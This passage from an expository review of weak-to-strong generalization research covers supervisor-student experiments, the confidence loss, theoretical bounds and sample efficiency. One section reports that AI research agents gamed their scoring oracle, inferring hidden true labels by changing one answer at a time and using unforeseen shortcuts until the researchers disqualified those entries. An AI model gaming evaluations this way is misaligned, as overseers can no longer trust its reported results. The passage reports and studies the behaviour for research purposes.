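The 2023 experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 public language datasets, with tasks such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, students almost always beat their supervisors. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very small, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

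Results were mixed on chess puzzles, where the models had to name the best move in a position. The PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. The large models had already learned a good deal of chess from pretraining, which included games by players rated 1800 or higher, and training on a poor supervisor's moves made some of them worse than they were without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues got better results by training in stages, with the smallest model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next. This method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the third task.

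That third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. Of the three tasks, it is the closest to how people supervise chatbots. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the replies, without telling it which the raters preferred. They left open why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks.

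### Why the student doesn't copy every mistake

Plain training on weak labels does not reward the student for correcting them. With unlimited labels and a perfect fit, the student would reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. Like the earlier argument for a ceiling, this one holds only in the ideal case.

In practice, the student model has limited training data and has already been pretrained. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and misreads sarcasm. A large model has already learned from pretraining what distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones, including sarcastic ones. A slight adjustment makes it output that distinction, which matches most of the small model's labels. To match the rest, it would have to learn how the small model misreads sarcasm, which takes more training.

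Two observations by Burns and colleagues fit this account. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though larger networks have more capacity to learn them. And when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Finding that peak requires true labels, so the result helps diagnose the problem but doesn't provide a usable method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument against long training.

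If this account is right, the kind of mistake a supervisor makes should matter as much as how many it makes. Burns and colleagues tested this with labels of equal accuracy. When they flipped true labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels, because it could not predict which ones were wrong and the errors averaged out. When they built the supervisor from a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake, the student was only slightly more accurate than the labels. Students also quickly learned to repeat the mistakes when the wrong labels were always on the longest questions.

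### The confidence loss

If copying is the danger, training can reward the student for trusting itself. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and Burns and colleagues added a second term to it:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂).

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a probability fits its target, and α is the weight given to f̂. The formula amounts to training the student towards a mixed target, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂.

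For example, suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 and the student 0.6, with α at 0.75, the value for the largest students. Plain training would pull the student down towards 0.3, and so towards "no". With the extra term, the student's 0.6 is rounded up to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student becomes more confident in its disagreement. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student learned what the task was from the supervisor's labels before its own predictions could outweigh them.

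With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, places the resulting student somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2. The students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few cases they matched the true answers more often than the labels they had trained on. The extra term made smaller students slightly worse, and it did not work on the human preference data.

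The method depends on the student being right where it disagrees with the weak labels. The extra term strengthens the student's existing predictions, so it would also strengthen a misconception from pretraining. It worked on these tasks because the large models could already produce most of the right answers. With true labels, five examples in the prompt often brought the largest models close to the performance of full fine-tuning. The weak labels seem to have served mainly to specify the task.

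### AI agents search for better methods

Burns and colleagues tried many other ways to improve the student, but most didn't help. By 2026, researchers could hand the search for better methods to AI agents, language models that plan work, write code and run it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the agents. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

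Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000. Each agent started with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without such suggestions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

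A high PGR does not show that the student learned much from its supervisor. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, all of which use the weak labels to some extent. They do not describe the method that reached 97%.

| Method | PGR | What it takes from the weak labels | What it takes from the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution strategy | 93% | which of two opposite readings is right; how much to trust each example; a first round of training | an internal pattern that separates better replies from worse; later tuning for confident, consistent answers |
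| Posterior labels | 78% | evidence about each answer, discounted where the supervisor seems unreliable | a first estimate of each answer |
| Overlap density | 75% | the labels for the half of the examples that it keeps | a test of which labels fit the way it groups similar examples |
| Two-stage curriculum | 68% | all the labels, starting with the most confident | only its pretraining |
| Epiplexity | 62% | a first set of labels, which it then refines | a measure of how much it learns from each example |

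(The last method borrows its name from Finzi and colleagues' measure.)

In the method that recovered 93% of the gap, the later tuning uses no labels. It rewards the student for confident verdicts that stay the same when the two replies are swapped. The weak labels matter mostly at the start, partly because a pattern found without labels doesn't show which side means "better". The method is therefore close to drawing out the student's knowledge without labels. The curriculum, which relies most directly on the supervisor, recovered less of the gap. Five methods are too few to establish a trend, but these results fit those of the confidence loss, where most of the improvement also came from the student's own knowledge.

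The 97% probably overstates what the agents achieved. They had no true labels in their workspace, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from the true labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents use the test questions to choose between methods. Agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not foreseen. Some changed one uncertain answer at a time and inferred the true label from the change in the score. On mathematics problems, one ignored the supervisor and had the student choose the most common answer. On coding problems, agents simply ran the code. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

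The methods' results on tasks the agents had not developed them for are better evidence. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. Another recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

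A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training data, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it tested the posterior-label method, which had scored 78%. On this data, the model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit those preferences because they asked the model only for a single letter, A or B, with no reasoning beforehand.

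### When the student ends up worse than its supervisor

Most of these tests used questions of the same kind as the training questions. In practice, people would label the questions they can handle and hope that the model learns to answer the ones they cannot. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the test questions differ in kind from the training questions. Plain training on weak labels failed in this setting, often leaving the student less accurate than its supervisors. They propose training on several weak supervisors at once and learning how much to trust each one during training. In their tests on such shifts, which covered images, text and human preferences, this method did over 30% better than the alternatives.

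Training a model on easy questions may not improve its performance on harder ones, even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with the correct answers. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Results were better on language tasks, where large models trained only on easy examples often did well overall.

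*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a less accurate supervisor can be the better choice, because the student inherits only some of a supervisor's errors. Suppose two graders are wrong equally often, one because they become harsh when tired and the other because they favour long answers. A student that reads only the answers cannot learn when the first grader is tired, so those errors look random to it and tend to average out, but it can easily learn the second grader's preference for long answers.

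Li and Cai make this exact for squared error and a simple kind of student, one that finds the closest fit to its labels from a fixed set of features. A supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student's error is then

student's error = A + (the part it can represent),

where A is the error that it would have even with perfect labels. The student beats the supervisor only if the part it can't represent is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Splitting the 5 into parts of 4 and 1, with A at 2, produces these numbers. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1. If it can represent only the larger, its error is 2 + 4, and it has become worse than its supervisors.

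It is unclear how often a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to the student in practice. Jeon and colleagues' method gave more weight to more accurate supervisors and did well. Li and Cai's experiments all use artificial data, and their proofs don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of language models. In one artificial set of supervisors, the correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

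### Does a small model stand in well for a person?

Applying these results to people assumes that a small model supervising a large one is analogous to a person supervising a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues list several ways this analogy might fail.

The pretraining data for Burns and colleagues' large models probably included many of the test tasks. They call this pretraining leakage and think it highly likely that the data contained science questions like those in one of their datasets. The strong model may therefore outperform its supervisor by recalling what better-informed people wrote. It could be harder to elicit answers that no person has ever given.

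In reply, the researchers describe an experiment with photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which named the right category 56.6% of the time. The students were two networks pretrained on unlabeled images, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each. With AlexNet's labels, the better student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%. The other student had a smaller gap to close and a PGR of 58%. So a student can beat its supervisor even when its pretraining data didn't include the answers. But people had made the categories and could sort the photographs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the same would happen with questions no person can answer.

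The analogy may also fail because human errors are easier to copy. Pretraining trains a language model to predict people's mistakes, but not those of a small model. Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case by adding a sentence stating the supervisor's label to every question, so that the student could copy it from the prompt. With plain training, the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to about 5%, though it stayed higher on several tasks.

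A model that could predict its human supervisors' verdicts well enough would be in nearly the same position as one that is given the verdicts in the question. Burns and colleagues accept that their results may therefore be too optimistic. They partly answer this concern by noting that the confidence loss still helped somewhat even when the verdict was in the question. As with voting, much depends on whether people's errors are scattered or shared, and a model will have seen a shared misconception many times in its training text. Burns and colleagues suggest checking more directly by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar.

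The experiment also relies on true labels, which wouldn't exist for a question that no person can answer. It uses them to train the weak supervisor, to calculate the ceiling and to find which methods work. Even the confidence loss uses a little outside information, since it rounds the student's answers so that half of them count as yes, which makes sense only because the researchers had balanced the datasets. Burns and colleagues reply that they used true labels only for science and evaluation. They admit they checked their methods against these labels many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of those checks. This guards against methods that suit only the cases used to develop them, but it doesn't help a developer without true labels judge whether a method has worked.

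Li and Cai prove that, in their setting, more unlabelled data cannot show whether training on a supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor. They construct two worlds in which the supervisors, the questions and the student's answers are identical and only the hidden truth differs. Training on one particular supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Any procedure without true labels must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A limited number of true labels can resolve this, often far fewer than it would take to train the student on true labels alone. A developer could get them by paying experts to check a sample, if experts can answer the questions. For questions experts can't answer, the labels would have to come from measurements, experiments or waiting to see what happens.

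## When a student provably beats its teacher

A mathematical proof could show that a student must have beaten its supervisor even when the developer has no true labels, as long as the proof's conditions hold. Theorists have offered several such proofs since 2023, and they usually call the weak supervisor the teacher. Their theorems compare the student only with this teacher, not with the best expert or with everything people have written.

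Li and Cai's two worlds differ only in the hidden truth, so every proof that a student beats its teacher has to assume something about that truth. The important question is whether anyone could check that assumption in a real language model.

### Errors the student cannot fit

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a very crude teacher as its main example. The teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student can improve on this teacher by correcting its wrong labels and by classifying reviews the teacher left unlabelled.

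A student that only counts words can fit the teacher's labels perfectly by giving weight to the two words the teacher uses and ignoring all others, but then it repeats every mistake and has to guess on the reviews the teacher didn't label. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The teacher labels "a horrible waste of time" correctly, "an incredible waste of time" wrongly and "a total waste of time" not at all. Because the three reviews have such similar lists, a simple classifier that gets the first right will tend to get the other two right as well.

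The proof requires two conditions. First, the student must be robust, meaning that it gives a review and its paraphrases the same label. Second, paraphrases must connect the reviews that the teacher labels correctly with those it labels wrongly. Among the negative reviews that the teacher labels, if the student is right about some sizeable share of the correctly labelled ones, the paraphrases of those reviews must include at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues call this property "expansion".

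A little arithmetic shows why this helps. Suppose there are two possible labels and the teacher is wrong on a share α of the reviews. Let a be the share on which the student corrects a wrong label, and b the share on which it spoils a correct one. The student then disagrees with the teacher on a + b of the reviews and is wrong on α − a + b, so

student's error = disagreement with the teacher + α − 2a.

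Expansion and robustness together guarantee that a is not too small. For a student that is robust on every review and fits the teacher's labels reasonably well, the theorem becomes

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c).

When c is zero, the bound shows only that the two kinds of error can add up. When c is large, the bound can fall below α, in which case the student must have beaten the teacher. An earlier bound for the same kind of training was 4α(1 − α), or 36% for a teacher that is wrong 10% of the time, so it could not explain how a student corrects any of its teacher's errors. Lang and colleagues also prove a version with a more realistic requirement, that the student give most reviews the same label as most of their paraphrases.

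They tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using a slightly tighter version of the bound.

| True class of review | Teacher's error | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly indicated that the student would beat the teacher on negative reviews. It gave no such guarantee for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse.

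The theorem's bound for unlabelled reviews requires paraphrases that link them to both correctly and wrongly labelled reviews. In the ideal case, where c is 1 and the student is fully robust, the student's error on the unlabelled reviews is at most (disagreement − α)/(1 − 2α). If the teacher is wrong on 10% of the reviews and the student disagrees with it on 14%, the student is wrong on at most 5% of the unlabelled ones. The bound is zero when the student disagrees with the teacher exactly as often as the teacher is wrong, as a student with all the right answers would. In the experiment, the student was wrong on 16% of the unlabelled negative reviews and 29% of the positive ones, compared with about 50% for guessing.

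Expansion comes closer to being measurable than any other assumption in this literature. Lang and colleagues generated paraphrases with language models, retrained the student on different samples and took the lowest value of c they found. This is a heuristic, because finding the true minimum is computationally intractable, and they describe their experiments as limited in scope. The measurement also requires true labels to identify the teacher's errors. Researchers could therefore measure expansion in a large language model only on questions with known answers, and would have to hope that the same value holds for questions nobody can answer. The student in these experiments was also a simple classifier on a frozen network, and a model whose weights can all change has far more freedom to fit the teacher's errors.

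### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to a quantity that a developer can measure without true labels. They call it the misfit, and it is the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training. For questions with numerical answers, and with error and misfit both measured as average squared differences, they prove that

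student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. Charikar and colleagues interpret the misfit as the part of the teacher's mistaken knowledge that the student did not learn.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the functions the student could learn must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. Second, training must find the function in the set closest to the teacher's. Third, the set must contain the true function.

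The proof is geometric and treats each function as a point, with the teacher outside the set and the truth inside it. Training places the student at the point of the set nearest to the teacher. In the triangle formed by the teacher, student and truth, the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the set and end up closer to the teacher, but the student is already at the closest point. The squares of the two sides that meet at this angle therefore add up to at most the square of the third side. Those two squares are the student's error and the misfit, and the third is the teacher's error, so the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit.

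An invented example shows what happens when the truth lies outside the set. Suppose a student has to give the same answer to two questions, and its teacher answers 1 and 3. The student's closest fit is to answer 2 both times, so it differs from the teacher by 1 on each question and the misfit is 1.

| True answers | Can the student express them? | Teacher's error | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
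| 3 and 3 | yes | 2 | at most 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 4 | no | 1 | at most 0 | 4 |

The teacher's answers, the student's answers and the misfit are the same in both rows. The student has half the teacher's error in the first row and four times the teacher's error in the second, although the formula predicts zero error there. A large misfit can therefore mean either that the student didn't copy the teacher's mistakes or that it couldn't learn what the teacher got right.

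Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a true function that lies near the set. If the best function in the set has a squared error of ε, the bound gains an extra term proportional to √ε, along with terms that shrink as the number of labels grows. Because of the square root, the extra term can be large even when ε is small. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, so the extra term could cancel the whole gain in the earlier example, depending on the constant in front.

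The bound also suggests choosing the teacher for which error minus misfit is smallest, but calculating that error requires true labels.

Language models mostly train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the bound to this case, but at a price. The misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another. For a yes-or-no question it is

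D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and the order of p and q matters. If the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 and the student 0.5, D(teacher‖student) is 0.37 and D(student‖teacher) is 0.51. Ordinary training minimizes the first, but the theorem requires a student that minimizes the second, so it does not cover the way developers normally fine-tune.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju also acknowledge that the set of functions a strong model can learn is often not convex. To address this, they train a weighted blend of many classifiers on top of the student's network, and they report that the gain closely matched the misfit when they used about 100 classifiers. Fine-tuning all of a language model's weights does not guarantee that the set is convex.

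It is easier to judge whether the set contains the truth, at least on questions with known answers. A developer can train a copy of the student on true labels, as Burns and colleagues did to find their ceiling. If that copy makes almost no errors, the truth lies in or near the set. For questions nobody can answer, the condition remains a strong assumption. When the network is frozen except for its last layer, the assumption is that pretraining has already produced everything needed for the right answer except the final weighted sum.

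### Selecting a concept from pretraining

Another group of proofs makes the role of pretraining explicit. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a mixture of concepts, such as the different personas it can adopt. Each concept has its own way of answering questions, and the prompt determines the weight of each. The teacher only has to indicate which concept people want.

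In the running example, the target concept is a pirate who answers questions correctly. The teacher, a small model called Falcon 7B, talks like a pirate but gets facts wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answers John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The student, GPT-3.5, already has both the facts and the pirate style.

Somerstep and colleagues show that plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers works poorly here. In their simplified version, each concept is a linear function of the question, and fine-tuning is a compromise between fitting the teacher's labels and staying close to the original model. A number η sets how strongly training pulls the student back towards the original. If E_T is the teacher's systematic error and E_O is the original model's, then

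student's error ≥ E_T/(1 + η)² + E_O · η²/(1 + η)² + a term that is never negative.

More labels don't remove this error, because the teacher and the original model are each wrong in a consistent way. With η at 0, the student's error is at least as large as the teacher's. With η at 1 and both errors at 0.4, the first two terms add up to 0.2. So the result shows that plain fine-tuning can't reach the truth, but it doesn't rule out a student that beats its teacher. If the teacher's errors are random, a student trained with η at 0 does approach the truth, though it needs more labels than it would if they were all correct.

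This is consistent with the misfit bound. The teacher in this model is a linear function, so a linear student with no pull towards the original can fit it exactly. The misfit and the guaranteed gain are then both zero.

The remedy that Somerstep and colleagues propose is to have the student rewrite the labels before it trains on them:

1. The developer puts some of the teacher's question-and-answer pairs in the student's prompt as examples.
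2. The student, with its weights unchanged, answers the remaining questions in the same manner.
3. The developer fine-tunes the student on these new answers instead of the teacher's.

In the pirate example, GPT-3.5 picked up the style from the teacher's answers and named Paul Newman. Somerstep and colleagues report that the method also helped GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini with mathematical reasoning and learning a way of explaining things.

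Their analysis treats the second step as Bayesian inference. After seeing the examples, the model gives each concept a weight proportional to its initial weight times e^(−m), where m is the total squared mismatch between the examples and what that concept predicts. Suppose the model starts with 90% on its standard persona and 10% on the pirate. Each of the teacher's answers adds 1.5 to m for the standard persona and, because of the factual errors, 0.5 for the pirate. After three examples the pirate has 69% of the weight, and after ten it has more than 99.9%. The model settles on the right concept as long as the teacher's answers match it better than they match the others, even though they never match it perfectly.

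Somerstep and colleagues assume that the teacher's function has no overlap with any concept except the wanted one. This assumption could easily fail with human teachers, because a model trained on human writing has also learned how misinformed people answer. If the supervisors share a misconception, their labels may match the concept "a person who believes this" better than "the correct answer", and the same inference would then select the misconception. The proof also assumes that the model treats the examples in its prompt as independent of each other, which they admit is a strong assumption.

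Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze the training of a small neural network step by step. Each input is a long list of numbers, and the right score for a task depends on one weighted sum of those numbers, whose weights define a direction. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller subspace that contains this direction, and the teacher has learned the direction. They prove that training on the teacher's outputs turns the student's neurons towards the direction, and that the number of examples required depends on the size of the subspace rather than the length of the list.

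The student surpasses the teacher in the researchers' sense because it learns the teacher's task and also keeps other abilities that the teacher never had. Their proof guarantees accuracy on that task only up to the teacher's own level, so the student doesn't necessarily beat the teacher at it. They simulated this with inputs of 1,024 numbers, 128-dimensional subspaces and two related tasks. Many of the neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect, and the neurons for the second task stayed at about 1.0 with theirs. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the network on true scores for the target task, neurons for the second task shifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction and lost what they had learned.

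Besides having weak labels, the student with the weak teacher trained mostly on inputs from the right subspace and on a transformed version of the teacher's scores. The comparison used neither, so the result doesn't show that weak labels are safer than true ones. Awano and Suzuki also leave out the network's final layer, so they prove that the directions for other tasks survive, but not that the network's answers on those tasks do.

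Researchers can search a real language model for subspaces that correspond to concepts, and Awano and Suzuki cite evidence that such subspaces exist. But researchers would again need questions with known answers to confirm that one of these subspaces corresponds to the correct answer rather than to a popular belief. These proofs also assume that the model has latent knowledge. They explain how weak labels could bring out that knowledge, but they don't establish whether a given model has it.

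### Students with no head start

A student can also beat its teacher without any pretraining. Medvedev and colleagues proved this in 2025 for random-feature networks, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses the same set-up in more detail. These networks have two layers. The first computes random features of the input and never changes, and training adjusts only the weights the second layer uses to add them up. The teacher has a limited number of features and fits the true labels as well as that number allows. The student has infinitely many features, which gives it more capacity than the teacher, but its trainable weights are all zero at first, so it starts with no information about the task.

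The student benefits from learning some things faster than others. The teacher's function is a sum of components, and after training for time t, the student has copied a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each, where ψ is how fast it learns that component. For example, a fast component might have a ψ of 1 and a slow one a ψ of 0.01.

| Training time | Share of fast component copied | Share of slow component copied |
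|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% |

If the truth consists of components the student learns quickly, and much of the teacher's error lies in components it learns slowly, then a student that stops training at time 5 has learned nearly all of the truth and little of that error. If it trains forever, it becomes an exact copy of the teacher.

Oliveira and Paquette find that when a target has a single degree of complexity and the teacher is large enough to learn it, the error of a student that stops training at the right time scales as the square of the teacher's. They also show that no stopping time can improve on this scaling. For a target scaled to size 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can't produce a student with an error below 0.01. The student may gain less over its teacher on targets that mix simple and complex parts, because each part calls for a different stopping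 time. The theorems concern formulas that approximate the networks' errors. Oliveira and Paquette assume that the formulas hold for the networks themselves, and their simulations closely match the formulas.

Besides its size, the student in these proofs has one advantage, a built-in preference for simple functions. If the truth were complex and the teacher's errors simple, stopping training early would preserve the errors. The right stopping time also depends on how complex the truth is, which a developer without true labels wouldn't know.

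*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a student that gains an ability its teacher lacks. The paper's artificial data resembles pictures in which some patches show a feature of the object and others show irrelevant background. Some features are easy to learn, like a dog's face, and others are hard, like its tail. A hard feature can appear in a positive or a negative form. Both forms indicate the same label, but the teacher is a linear network, so it responds to them in opposite ways. The teacher therefore does no better than chance on pictures with only hard features.

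The student is a nonlinear network that starts from small random weights. Many of the training pictures show both a face and a tail, and the teacher can label these correctly from the face alone. The student learns from them that tails also indicate dogs. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student can label almost every test picture correctly, including those with only a tail, while still disagreeing with many of the teacher's labels. In their experiments, this advantage disappeared when they trained the student until it fitted those labels perfectly. This is the kind of label correction Lang and colleagues describe, except that here the student learned the relevant features during training instead of pretraining.

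In both cases the student has a more capable network than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), removes that difference too. Teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, follow the same training rule, and train without stopping early. The teacher learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the teacher's answers to m new inputs. The student beats the teacher only when m is within a certain range.

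A simple invented example shows how a student can beat its teacher. Suppose the true formula is y = x₁, but the teacher has learned y = x₁ + 0.5x₂. When several formulas fit the data, the training rule selects the one with the smallest coefficients.

- With no labelled inputs, the student learns nothing and answers zero every time.
- With one labelled input, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the teacher's label is 1. Any formula y = x₁ + bx₂ fits, and the rule picks b = 0, so the student learns the exact truth.
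- With a second input in which x₂ isn't zero, only the teacher's own formula fits both labels, and the student copies the error.

The student beat its teacher partly because of the input it happened to get. If that one input had been x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the student would have learned only the teacher's mistake. In larger models, whether the student improves on the teacher depends on how the inputs vary and how noisy the teacher's labels were. Under some conditions, the student beats the teacher in two separate ranges of m, but not between them.

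Zeinalpour and Najafi call the limited number of inputs an active bottleneck because it keeps the student from reproducing the teacher in full. In their analysis of a student with more features than its teacher, the student's scarcer resource, either features or labelled inputs, determines how much of the teacher's error it inherits. When features are scarcer, extra labelled inputs help instead of hurting. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account of linear regression, in which the student filters out noise that training left in the teacher. The account covers both stronger students and students identical to their teachers.

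Large language models don't satisfy the assumptions of any of these proofs, which concern linear models, random features or very small networks. But the proofs imply that a student should lose its advantage if it trains for too long or on too many of the teacher's labels, and researchers can test this. Training for too long would explain the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than its teacher.

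So beating a teacher does not by itself prove latent knowledge. The students in these proofs contained no right answers before training. They did better because training stopped early, they saw few labels, or their networks were better suited to fitting the truth than the teacher's errors. The same effects could account for some of the gap that pretrained students recover, and measuring the performance gap recovered doesn't distinguish these effects from knowledge the students already had.

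To test whether pretraining explains the student's gain, one could train a copy of its network that had not been pretrained on the same weak labels. If the copy gained as much as the pretrained student, pretraining would not explain the gain. If it gained nothing, pretraining would matter, but perhaps only by giving similar texts similar representations, as SentenceBERT does for film reviews. Stronger evidence comes from how little training a model needs. Putting five correct examples in the prompt greatly improved the performance of Burns and colleagues' largest models. Filtering out a teacher's mistakes cannot explain that improvement, because the examples contained none.

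## How few examples bring out what a model already knows

The inference from sample efficiency is that the fewer examples a model needs to do a task well, the more of the task it must have known already. Five examples in a prompt, for instance, might run to a few hundred words. If they greatly improve the model's answers to thousands of other questions, most of what it needs for those answers must have come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

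In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) argues that because a model learned to solve competition problems from 1,000 examples, the ability "must already be latent in the pretrained weights". This follows only if 1,000 examples are too few to teach the ability from scratch.

### What a label can teach

Suppose a learner has a finite set of candidate rules, H, one of which is correct. A rule is anything that gives an answer to every question, such as "say yes if the review is positive". The learner sees n random questions with correct labels and picks any rule that fits them all. By a standard result of learning theory, the chosen rule will have an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

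n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of rules.

The proof starts with a rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of all questions. Such a rule fits one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and n of them with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one such rule fits all n labels is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εn). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for n gives the formula.

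With ε and δ both at 0.05, the learner has a 95% chance of finding a rule that is at least 95% accurate.

| Number of candidate rules | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | about 200 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | about 340 |
| 2^1000 | about 13,900 |

Doubling the number of possible rules adds only about 14 labels, however complicated each rule is. Pretraining helps by shrinking the set of possible rules. A network with random weights could learn an astronomical number of rules, most of them senseless, while slight adjustments to a pretrained network lead to a much smaller number of sensible ones.

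The formula gives a number of labels that is always enough, but a learner might succeed with fewer, so success with few labels doesn't strictly prove that the set was small. A cruder count supports that conclusion better. There are only 2ⁿ ways to label n yes-or-no questions, so ten labels can lead to at most 1,024 different trained models if the questions and the training procedure stay the same. Pretraining, the design of the network, the training procedure and the wording of the questions must have determined everything else about the trained model.

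Written demonstrations carry far more information than yes-or-no labels. If 1,000 solutions run to 4,000 tokens each, and each token contains just one bit that the model could not have predicted, the solutions carry 4 million bits in total. They could therefore teach the model a good deal of new material.

The number of examples also measures only what the supervisor tells the model, not what the model works out during training. AlphaZero was given only the rules of its games and learned to play well through computation. A small number of examples therefore points to latent knowledge only when the training was also too short, or the practice too narrow, to have created the ability.

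### A thousand written examples

*LIMA* (2023) gave the inference its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach the format. LIMA's developers chose 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses all in the style of a helpful assistant. They took some from question-and-answer forums and wrote others themselves.

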